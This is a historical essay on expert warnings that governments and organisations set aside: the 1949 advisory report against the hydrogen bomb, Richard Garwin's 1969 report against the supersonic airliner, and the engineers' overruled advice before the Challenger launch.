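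Nobody knew how to ignite a hydrogen bomb. By February 1944, scientists at Los Alamos feared that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to reach the hundreds of millions of degrees it needed, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' debate. Adding tritium, a form of hydrogen that ignites more easily, seemed to solve the problem, but tritium was extremely hard to produce.

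The General Advisory Committee told the Commission that more theory would help, but only a full test could show whether a design worked, and many tests might be needed. The members still thought that an imaginative and concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years.

Making tritium would also mean making fewer ordinary bombs, because the same reactors could make plutonium instead. Opponents of the Super argued that the country would lose about as much as it gained. McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, disputed this in a letter to Truman that November, arguing that without a Super programme nobody would build the new reactors quickly, so there would be little extra plutonium to lose. The State Department published the letter as *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*.

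The opponents also doubted that the extra power was worth much. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly with its energy raised to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb with 100 times the energy destroys about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times. The committee's majority gave nearly the same range, 20 to 100. By McMahon's figures, 143 atomic bombs could destroy the same 1,000 square miles as one large Super, or about seven square miles each. Moscow covered about 120 square miles, so about 17 atomic bombs would have been enough to destroy it.

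McMahon thought the same figures favoured the Super. An attacker who used a few Supers on the largest industrial areas could save hundreds of atomic bombs for airfields and naval bases, and hit everything within hours, before the enemy could recover. A Super could also miss by ten miles and still destroy its target. He called his opponents inconsistent for claiming that the Super would do no more than the existing stockpile and also that it needed a special prohibition. But the two claims are compatible, because few Soviet cities were big enough to require a Super, so it might add little to American strength and still kill enormous numbers of people wherever it was used.

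### The two annexes

All eight members at the meeting hoped the country could avoid developing the Super, and they agreed that it would be wrong to commit to an all-out effort at that moment. They disagreed about whether to renounce the weapon unconditionally, so they attached two separate opinions, which the covering letter described as not part of the report.

Conant wrote the majority annex, and Oppenheimer and four others signed it. They believed that "a super bomb should never be produced" and argued that its danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. Using a Super would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, they wrote, and because its power had no upper limit, it might become a weapon of genocide. They also argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the United States could respond with atomic bombs to comparable effect.

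Fermi and Rabi used harsher language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their recommendation was less absolute. They wanted Truman to tell the world that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors. The Commission told Truman that the two men would give up the Super only if the Soviet Union promised to do the same, which is firmer than anything in their annex. However, Galison and Bernstein conclude that Fermi reluctantly thought the United States would have to build the weapon if the Soviets did.

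The committee reconsidered the question on December 2 and 3, and Oppenheimer reported that no member wanted to change his view.

### From the commissioners to Truman

The Commission normally decided on new weapons itself, after consulting the Defense Department. It referred this decision to the president because the consequences were so large and McMahon's committee seemed likely to act within weeks. Lilienthal sent Truman the Commission's memorandum of November 9, which showed that the commissioners were divided (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super at that time. One of Smyth's arguments was that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a programme running at full speed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction,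 and to proceed with the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Dean feared that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and shake Western Europe's confidence.

The memorandum and the annex differed on how soon the Soviet Union might build a Super. Most of the advisers had said it was by no means certain that the Soviets would produce one within a decade. The commissioners, including the three who opposed the weapon, told Truman that the Soviets could probably build one about as quickly as the Americans.

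On November 23 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They called it imperative to find out whether a thermonuclear (fusion) explosion was feasible. Though they had no more claim to expertise in ethics than the physicists did, they also concluded that military considerations "decisively outweigh" any social, psychological or moral objections.

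In his letter, McMahon attacked the opponents' "false, horror-inspired logic". He asked how one Super that burned 1,000 square miles could be worse than 143 atomic bombs that together burned the same area. He reminded Truman that for more than a year the Commission's own weapons programme had envisaged a Super by about 1958, and that nobody in authority had protested.

Truman gave the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, made up of Johnson, Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State. The debate became public. *The New York Times* printed a long article about the weapon on January 18, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee endorsed it on January 29.

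The special committee met Truman briefly on January 31. The same day, he wrote to Lilienthal directing the Commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Defense Department (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950). Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) publicly announced that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

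### Whether Truman had already decided

Truman probably had not made a final decision before he received the report. Lilienthal, Strauss and McMahon all wrote to him in November as if the choice were still open. He sent the Commission's memorandum to Acheson on November 14, then waited for the special committee. This evidence is not proof, because a president can use a committee to make a settled choice look careful.

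Truman's public statement gives a better idea of how he saw the choice. He presented it as part of his duty to make sure the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor. For a president who thought that way, the most important question was whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, and even the advisers who opposed building an American one could not rule that out. The report reached him in time but may have had little chance of changing his mind.

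The order to test feasibility also made it easier to say yes, since finding out whether a weapon would work sounds like a smaller step than building one. The General Advisory Committee had explained that no such smaller step existed for the Super, because the only way to establish that it worked was to build and explode one. The same day, Truman ordered the strategy review that became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. His other advisers saw the difficulty too. *NSC 68* quotes the paper that recommended the review, which raised the question of whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the larger decisions. Truman went ahead with the programme before the review was done.

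The report had a more visible effect on Lilienthal, who told Truman he found its comments "most persuasive". He also had his own reason to agree with it, because he thought Americans already relied too much on atomic weapons.

### Whether the moral argument weakened the advice

Strauss (1949) argued in his November 25 *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that the Commission was straying outside its field. It was competent to advise on whether the weapon would work, how long it would take and how much material it would need. But the weapon's military value was a matter for the Defense Department, and the diplomatic effects of renouncing it were for the State Department. This objection applied even more strongly to the Commission's scientific advisers.

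Strauss also quoted a report from June 1945 in which some of the same scientists had called thermonuclear reactions one of the most important subjects for study. Galison and Bernstein document several such reversals. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported the Super during the war and opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945. Fermi was urging work on it again by early 1947, and kept doing so until October 1949. Oppenheimer and Conant had also endorsed the Commission's efforts, despite some doubts, until shortly after the Soviet test. Neither the Soviet atomic bomb nor the proposal for a crash programme in the autumn of 1949 had made deuterium harder to ignite, so a sceptical reader could reasonably conclude that the advice was not based on the physics.

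In the committee's defence, the Commission had asked whether the country would use the weapon, which nobody can answer without considering what it would do to people. The members put most of their moral argument in the annexes, but they also warned in the main report that using the Super would take the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had. Their critics also went beyond technical matters. Strauss told Truman that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the bomb for moral reasons.

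The 1949 advice would not have succeeded even if it had left out the ethics, as JASON later did. JASON could argue that nuclear weapons would not work well against guerrillas, but the technical part of the 1949 report described a weapon of unlimited power that would probably work. Most of the case against building it therefore had to rest on non-technical grounds.

The moral argument made the technical part easier to attack. McMahon thought the committee had made the odds of success sound worse than they were, in "an attempt to dampen feelings of urgency". York answered that, given what anyone knew in 1949, the forecast could hardly have been more positive. The later record supports York. But if Truman's main concern was a Soviet monopoly, a purely technical report would probably have led him to the same decision.

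### How the forecasts turned out

The committee had been right to doubt the Super, the design it knew. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* stated that it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or economically sensible. The main unsolved problem with the Super was whether a cylinder of deuterium, once lit at one end, would keep burning along its length.

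In the spring of 1951, while scientists were finishing calculations for a test, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised a better design, in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of any size. The first test of this design, codenamed Mike, took place on November 1, 1952, and released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, about 1,000 times as much as the first atomic bombs. The design removed most of the committee's technical objections, but the moral objections remained.

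| Forecast or warning from late 1949 | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Better than even chance of a weapon within five years | General Advisory Committee | The first test came after three years |
| Success possible in early 1952 | McMahon | The first test came that November |
| Development might take about two years | Strauss | It took nearly three |
| By no means certain that the Soviets would have one within a decade | Majority annex | They tested one in November 1955, after six years |
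| Perhaps ten explosions might dangerously pollute the atmosphere | Lilienthal and the other commissioners | Within weeks, new studies raised the number to many hundreds |

The committee did best on the technical question of whether the bomb could be built, which was closest to its expertise. Its forecast came true, but through an idea that nobody had thought of at the time.

### Whether a delay would have been safe

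In 1945 Teller told Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, the most they could do was delay it by some years. York argued, in his 1975 article and in his book *The Advisors*, that a delay of a few years would have been worthwhile. With luck, he thought, neither side would have found the crucial idea until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and he believed they were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the chance of such an outcome at much less than even, but thought it was valuable enough to justify a small risk.

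To assess the risk, York imagined that the United States gave up the Super in 1950 and the Soviet Union did not. The Soviets would still have tested a bomb of a few hundred kilotons in August 1953, as they did, which used some fusion fuel but was not a Super. The United States would already have had a 500-kiloton fission bomb, so it would not have been behind. The test would have alarmed Washington, which would have started a large programme of its own with faster computers and several more years of fusion research.

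In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets still tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. He estimated that the Americans would have tested one between September 1955 and April 1956. Turning a prototype into many usable weapons typically takes years, and the United States had more production capacity, so a gap of a few months would have mattered little. He thought the Soviets would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958, because without the Mike test they would not have been shown that a better design existed or had its fallout to study.

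How much the Soviets learned from Mike is a guess. York's worst case does not depend on that guess, so it is the stronger part of his argument, although it assumes that the Americans would have reacted quickly. York also had information that Truman lacked. In January 1950 nobody knew when the Soviets would test a hydrogen bomb, or that the 500-kiloton fission bomb would work. York compared arsenals, but Dean also had political worries. Western European governments might have lost confidence in the United States even if the military balance had stayed the same.

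### What the advice cost Oppenheimer

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, now chaired by Strauss, held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance, which gave him the access to secret information he needed to advise on weapons. The case covered both his past links with Communists and his advice on the Super. Time's *National Affairs* printed some of the questioning. Oppenheimer said the committee had made clear to the commissioners that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. The questioner read him the line from the majority annex that a Super should never be produced, and asked whether this opposed only a crash programme. "No," Oppenheimer answered. "It opposed the program."

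The Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance and declared him a security risk. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, told the hearing that Oppenheimer was "being pilloried because he had strong opinions". *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an edited transcript, includes the testimony. The public could not judge the 1949 report for itself because the government kept it secret until 1974. By some accounts, Conant's position on the bomb kept him from becoming president of the National Academy of Sciences.

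It is hard to know how many later advisers kept quiet as a result, because people rarely record the objections they decide not to make. But the hearing gave them a reason to be careful, since an opponent might now one day read an adviser's classified opinion back to him as evidence about his loyalty. This risk would deter blunt written statements more than private doubts, and would most affect scientists whose influence depended on a security clearance.

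But scientists kept objecting. Rabi, who had signed the harsher annex, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee in 1952 and kept the post after the hearing. The JASON scientists wrote unwelcome reports in 1966. When Weinberg explained why they had left morality out, he did not mention fear for their careers.

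## The 1969 report against the American supersonic airliner

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and nuclear strikes in Vietnam in 1966 advised the government in secret. The physicist Richard Garwin also advised it in secret in early 1969, when he chaired a panel that urged the White House to stop paying for a supersonic airliner. President Richard Nixon continued the project and kept the report confidential. The next year Garwin argued against the airliner before Congress, using only public information. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, five months before the government released the report. The report's text therefore cannot have changed the vote, but Garwin may have influenced it.

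### The aircraft and its problems

President John F. Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic transport, or SST, in June 1963 to keep the American lead in long-range aircraft. Britain and France were already developing the Concorde. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), a history by two physicists who wanted more scientists to speak out, reports that Kennedy named three dangers that might justify changing or ending the project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics and intolerable sonic booms.

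An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as an explosive boom. The boom is heard across a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic part of the flight. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the SST project, tested public tolerance by exposing Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot (psf), less than the SST would produce. In a poll afterwards, 73% of residents questioned thought they could learn to live with such booms. But more than 15,000 people had complained, and almost 5,000 had filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster.

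Boeing won the contract with wings that swung back in flight, then admitted that the machinery was too heavy. The FAA chose a much larger aircraft instead of cancelling the project.

| | Kennedy's 1963 target | Boeing's later design |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
| Boom while cruising | Below 1.5 psf | 2 psf |
| Boom while accelerating | Below 2 psf | 3.5 psf |
| Engine noise | No louder than existing jets | Far louder than any modern jet, measured to the side |

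Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 psf to thunder or an explosion at close range.

### Two reviews and Nixon's decision

When Nixon took office in January 1969, he announced a reassessment of the supersonic transport (SST), which produced two reviews. Officials from several departments carried out one. Their panels reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable, and that airport noise would lead to complaints and lawsuits. They saw "a large element of doubt" about whether the SST could compete with ordinary jets. They also doubted that the Concorde was viable, which undercut the original reason for hurrying.

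Garwin's panel carried out the other review. According to a court opinion on the report, *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr* (Bazelon, 1971), Nixon had asked his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, for an "independent assessment", and DuBridge convened outside experts to help him. When Nixon learned of the panel, he asked to see its report, and DuBridge sent it to him with his own evaluation. Primack and von Hippel call the report even more unfavourable than the officials' review. It recommended ending the development contracts and withdrawing government support from the prototype programme.

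On September 23, 1969, about six months after receiving both reviews, Nixon announced that the project would continue. He said he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport, which had also been Kennedy's main reason. A president who valued that lead for its own sake could accept all the experts' findings on noise and profits and still go ahead. Nixon had also received more favourable assessments from airlines and aeronautical experts.

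Nixon made one concession to the critics when his transportation secretary announced that the SST would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. The reviews may have contributed to this, but so may the public campaign against sonic booms, which had been running for two years. The promise was not very firm. In 1970 Nixon told a group of schoolchildren that by 1980 they would fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half, which would require supersonic flight over land. The FAA did not ban commercial sonic booms over land until 1972.

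### What Congress and the public heard

The officials' review became public first. *The New York Times* reported its negative conclusions in March 1969, and Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin pressed the administration until it released the documents that autumn. Congress still approved the SST funding, by about the same wide margins as in earlier years. The SST's main supporters in the Senate came from Washington, Boeing's home state, and sat on committees that controlled billions of dollars in other spending, so few colleagues wanted to oppose them. The vote is the best available hint of what would have happened if Nixon had also published the Garwin report in 1969.

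Meanwhile, officials misdescribed the advice they had received. In August 1970 William Magruder, who directed the project, told a Senate committee that, according to the government's scientific advisers, there was no evidence that the SST was likely to do significant environmental harm. Von Hippel and Primack (1972) compared his statement with the officials' review, whose environmental panel had found nearly the opposite.

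DuBridge publicly changed his position. In March 1969 he had advised against subsidising an aircraft with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". By April 1970 he was writing that he shared the president's faith that American industry would solve the problems. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) recounts that he also told Reuss it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the Garwin report was "highly critical". Reuss could not check this without the report. DuBridge replied "I am a soldier" when another congressman questioned him.

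DuBridge's public mention of the report led several committees to invite Garwin to testify. Garwin described how the FAA had loosened the contract each time Boeing missed a requirement, until it was unclear whether the aircraft would fit existing airfields. His best-known claim was that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The SST would produce 125 perceived-noise decibels, against a limit of 108 for new subsonic jets. Decibels are logarithmic, so a gap of 17 means that one SST equals 10^1.7, or about 50, jets at the limit. The Department of Transportation disputed the comparison, but the technical witnesses agreed with Garwin. The comparison does make the difference sound larger than it would have seemed to a listener, because ten extra decibels on this scale only double the perceived noisiness. One SST would have seemed about three times as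 noisy as one jumbo jet.

Russell Train, who had served on the officials' review and now chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, also testified. He warned in May 1970 that 500 supersonic aircraft might raise the water content of the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100% over several years, which could damage the ozone layer. An aide to Senator William Proxmire, the project's leading opponent, said his warning gave a "stamp of seriousness" to fears that people had dismissed as scare stories. By 1974 scientists thought that water vapour might matter less than Train had feared, and that nitrogen oxides from the engines might matter more.

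### Whether Garwin changed the vote

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1969 | Nixon receives the two reviews |
| September 23, 1969 | Nixon announces that the SST will continue |
| Autumn 1969 | The officials' review becomes public, and Congress still approves the money |
| May 1970 | Garwin and Train testify, and the House approves the money by only 176 to 172 |
| December 1970 | The Senate rejects the money by 52 to 41 |
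| March 1971 | Congress ends the funding |
| April 13, 1971 | An appeals court rules on the Garwin report |
| August 17, 1971 | The White House science office releases it |

The Senate vote did not end the project immediately. As the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023) explains, a temporary law continued all transport funding until March 31, 1971. The new Congress then extended that funding to the end of June for everything except the SST.

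Garwin also wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited SST supporters in Congress. Peter Koff, an officer of two groups that opposed the aircraft, said that a 90-minute conversation with Garwin did more than anything else to turn Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire against it. Koff was not neutral, since he was also the lawyer suing for the report. Even if he was right about McIntyre, one vote did not decide the December result, because six senators would have had to vote the other way to reverse it.

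The SST's defeat also has strong rival explanations. *The Great Boomdoggle*, a history based on archives and interviews with activists, attributes it mainly to the sonic boom. It divides the opposition into three phases, led by the Swedish aviation expert Bo Lundberg, then by the physicist William Shurcliff, and finally by the Coalition Against the SST. Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his spare time, using only public information. The coalition helped persuade 15 economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements against the project.

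Primack and von Hippel think that Congress withdrew its support mainly because the budget was tight and other needs seemed more pressing, and that expert testimony settled the matter. The 1970 elections made the SST a national issue, after which its supporters could no longer save it by trading favours. Some senators may even have voted against it to please their constituents, expecting it to pass as it always had. Money was still the main issue the day before the House voted in March. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1971), Representative Brooks pointed out that the public would recover its investment through royalties only if the aircraft met certain specifications, such as titanium construction.

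Garwin probably helped to change some votes, but the record doesn't show that the SST would have survived without him.

### The lawsuit over the report

Reuss had twice asked DuBridge for the Garwin report. In May 1970 John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest aides, refused, saying it contained opinions and recommendations prepared for the president. Gary Soucie of the environmental group Friends of the Earth and Lloyd Tupling of the Sierra Club then sued DuBridge's successor, Edward David, under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. A trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the science office was part of the president's staff and not an agency.

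The appeals court disagreed in *Soucie v. David*. Bazelon, the chief judge, held that the office was an agency because it evaluated federal science programmes as well as advising the president, and that the report was one of its records. The court did not order the report's release, but sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether any of the Act's exemptions applied. One exemption protected advice and recommendations within the government, but not normally purely factual material. The trial judge could therefore have read the report privately, removed the protected passages and released the rest.

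David released the report before the judge could do so. In a letter printed in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971), he said he wanted to dispel the impression that the government was hiding facts. He added that other reviews had recommended continuing the SST, and that releasing the report did not mean endorsing it. The judge dismissed the case on August 30. The plaintiffs got the report too late to use it against the SST, but they had established that agencies like the science office had to answer requests like theirs.

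### Whether advisers should speak out

The usual argument for confidentiality is that leaders will not ask for frank advice if they expect to read it in a newspaper. Judge Wilkey, writing separately in *Soucie v. David*, added that voters hold the president, not his advisers, responsible for a decision. The Operations Research Society of America was stricter. In its 1971 guidelines, it told analysts to report a study's results only to the organisation that sponsored it, unless the sponsor allowed wider disclosure.

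In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) reject the comparison between a science adviser's duty and a lawyer's duty to a client. A private client pays a lawyer to win, but a science adviser is supposed to serve the whole country. If one branch of government has nearly all the experts, Congress and the public have nobody to argue their side. But Garwin used the same comparison to defend his testimony. He told an interviewer that he felt "like a lawyer who has many clients", and could work for a second client as long as he did not use information from the first. The analogy is weaker than he suggested, because lawyers generally may not act against a former client in the same dispute.

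Secrecy also lets leaders claim support they do not have. In 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced a limited missile defence aimed at China. He named seven eminent scientists who opposed a larger system aimed at the Soviet Union, but did not mention that six of them opposed the limited one too. Such misuse can make experts as unwilling to give advice as leaks make leaders unwilling to ask for it. A leader of JASON's 1966 summer study told Primack and von Hippel that he had been "a dupe" and had resigned from all his government advisory posts.

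As a compromise, Wilkey proposed letting an adviser say anything in public about the SST except what he had told the president. Garwin seems to have kept to this rule. It let Congress hear his technical judgement and protected the president's private discussions, but it also kept Garwin from contradicting DuBridge about what the report said. Outside evaluators of AI systems now argue with companies over similar limits on what they may publish.

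Publication doesn't prevent misunderstanding either. In 1968 a National Academy of Sciences panel published a report on sonic booms, and *The New York Times* ran the headline "Sonic Boom Damage Called 'Very Small.'" The panel had meant that a single boom was unlikely to damage a particular building. Von Hippel and Primack calculated the yearly number of exposures, counting one person exposed to one boom as one exposure. For 400 SSTs, each flying 10,000 supersonic miles a day over a strip 50 miles wide with 60 people per square mile, the total was more than four trillion. Earlier tests had led to damage awards of $222 to $600 per million exposures, depending on how analysts counted the population. At that rate, annual awards would have been roughly $1 billion to $3 billion. Readers needed someone who understood the report to explain it, but the panel's later clarification got no press coverage.

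An adviser who goes public may lose access to leaders and be replaced by someone more compliant. Primack and von Hippel answer that advisers overestimate how much they will achieve later by staying quiet now. They also claim in their preface that, in every controversy they studied, scientists' public activities influenced the outcome more than confidential advice did. But they chose issues that had become national debates, which left out projects that a president quietly dropped on confidential advice and reports that leaders never requested because they feared a public quarrel.

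### The end of the President's Science Advisory Committee

Garwin belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Dwight Eisenhower had brought into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. Garwin's public dissent over the SST is an obvious possible reason, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

Presidents had disagreed with their scientists for years. In The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential advisors why so much secrecy*, the former science adviser George Kistiakowsky recalled that in the committee's early days he fought the military over weapons proposals entirely in secret. He thought the public debate was new. Jerome Wiesner, another former adviser, said that Lyndon Johnson had already disagreed with scientists several times before he became president, including over the SST, which Johnson supported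 and Wiesner opposed. The committee also lost influence when Johnson approved the missile defence in 1967, before Nixon took office.

The American Institute of Physics lists Garwin as a member of the committee until 1972, two years after he testified. The long delay is a reason to doubt that Nixon abolished the committee to punish him.

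## Warnings set aside inside organisations: Challenger and Fukushima

Engineers inside a company usually have to send a warning up through their own managers, whereas Richard Garwin could take his objections to Congress because he did not work for the airliner's manufacturer. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised in writing against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. Their managers reversed the advice the same night, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch the next day, killing all seven people aboard. In 2008, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) estimated internally that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Executives sent the method behind the estimate out for further study. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

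### The damaged seals

Each shuttle booster was a steel case, built from segments and filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings in each joint were meant to keep hot gas from escaping. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, concluded that the seals had failed in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster.

NASA had known for years that the seals were a weak point. From December 1982 it classed them as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and that a failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. In January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, hot gas got past the first O-ring in two joints and left jet-black grease. Thiokol calculated that the coldest O-ring on that flight was at 53°F.

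Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. In July 1985, after another flight came back with damage to a second, inner ring, he imposed a launch constraint, which barred further flights unless someone waived it. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

All those flights returned safely, which made the waivers look reasonable, but a run of successes is weak evidence against a small risk. Before the *Challenger* disaster, there had been 24 successful shuttle launches. If every launch had a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 launches without one would still be about 62% (0.98^24).

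Information about the damage was also lost as it moved up through NASA. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, later searched the files and found that the booster managers had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so they never had to log and formally resolve it. Mulloy told the Commission that everyone had known about the problem, but the commissioners found no mention of it in several inches of paperwork certifying that *Challenger* was ready to fly.

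### How Thiokol changed its advice

On the afternoon of January 27, the day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that forecasters expected a freezing night in Florida. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, passed on a forecast of about 26°F for launch time. He asked them to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, because he wanted an engineering decision, not a management one.

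At about 8:45 that evening, Eastern time, the engineers presented their case by telephone to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida, who had the charts by fax. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that cold rubber is hard and slow to move into place, and compared using it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The joint would flex as the booster ignited, so if the first rubber ring sealed too late, the second might no longer be able to seal.

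Someone on the line pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had far more soot. When the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He said he had been trying to get data on the rubber's resilience since October and knew only that the conditions were "away from goodness".

In his last chart, Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which they had flown. Joseph Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch given this advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

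Hardy's statement is the best evidence that the engineers' advice could have stopped the launch. He made it before anyone knew what would happen, and both Boisjoly and Mulloy remembered it. NASA's managers challenged the engineers' advice until Thiokol's own managers replaced it with a recommendation to launch. They did not overrule the contractor, and they may not have been willing to.

Mulloy had some reasonable objections. The 53°F limit was only the lowest temperature Thiokol had experience with, and nobody had shown that the seals became dangerous just below it. NASA's launch rules set no limit for joint temperature, and Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that the limit for air temperature was 31°F. He objected to adding a new rule on the eve of a launch, and said that with a 53°F limit the shuttle might not fly until April. He also cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed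 at 30°F, though the engineers had used a test device, not a real joint.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but Thiokol's staff stayed off the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, using a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager made the decision. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second would seal if the first failed.

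At about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly still thought the launch was wrong, but he believed managers had the right to decide once they had heard the engineers. Hardy asked for the new advice in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

The witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed Thiokol. McDonald testified to the Presidential Commission that Thiokol was told to reassess its data because NASA found the 53°F limit unacceptable. Mulloy denied giving any such direction, and Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him. The commissioners concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony supports this conclusion, since he said that hearing Hardy was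 appalled had made him wonder what he had missed.

### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

NASA normally expected contractors to show before a launch that their hardware was ready. Boisjoly thought the teleconference had reversed this, so that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that flying was unsafe. Lund later agreed. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he testified, and Thiokol could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. He said it took him several days to notice the reversal.

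Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such proof was impossible. Five of the joints on *Challenger* held during the flight that killed the crew, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that the cold would make every joint fail would have been wrong.

Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, later estimated the risk from the records of earlier flights. They used logistic regression, which in its simplest form assumes that

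log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

where *p* is the probability of heat damage to an O-ring, *t* is the temperature, and the data determine *a* and *b*. A negative *b* means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls, and they found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They then estimated how likely the joints were to fail catastrophically. At 31°F, which they took as the launch temperature, the probability was at least 13%. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%.

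Under the standard that Lund described, engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail in order to stop the launch. Boisjoly could not have done so even if he had known the 13% figure that night, because the boosters would probably have worked. NASA's usual standard required managers to show that the launch was safe, so a 13% chance of losing the crew would have stopped it.

The exact figure is uncertain because no shuttle had flown with O-rings near 31°F. The statisticians had to extend their curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight, and a curve of another shape would give a different figure. They also did this work after the accident. On the night of the launch decision, neither side had a figure. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA had assessed the shuttle's overall risks only qualitatively. The managers who asked Boisjoly to quantify his fear had no figure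 for the risk they were accepting, but only he had to justify not having one. Testers with doubts about an unreleased AI model can likewise be asked for a figure when the people deciding on its release have none.

### Whether better charts would have helped

Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, blamed the engineers' presentation. Thiokol's charts were partly handwritten and listed figures from various past launches. Tufte argued that a proper display of all the data could have been much more persuasive, according to LibreTexts' statistics textbook *Data Visualization*.

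Tufte's criticism applies to the weakest point in the engineers' case. Participants compared the flight at 75°F with one cold flight, and because both had soot, temperature seemed not to matter. Flights without damage are just as informative. If most warm launches came back clean, one sooty warm launch is an exception, but nobody can see that by comparing only two damaged flights.

In reply, *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002) disputed the charge that the engineers were at fault. The engineers had asked for the data needed to explain the soot on the cold flight and had not received it. They had also warned that continuing to fly without an explanation could be catastrophic, and the forecast for January 28 was far outside their experience. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the testimony supports much of the paper's account.

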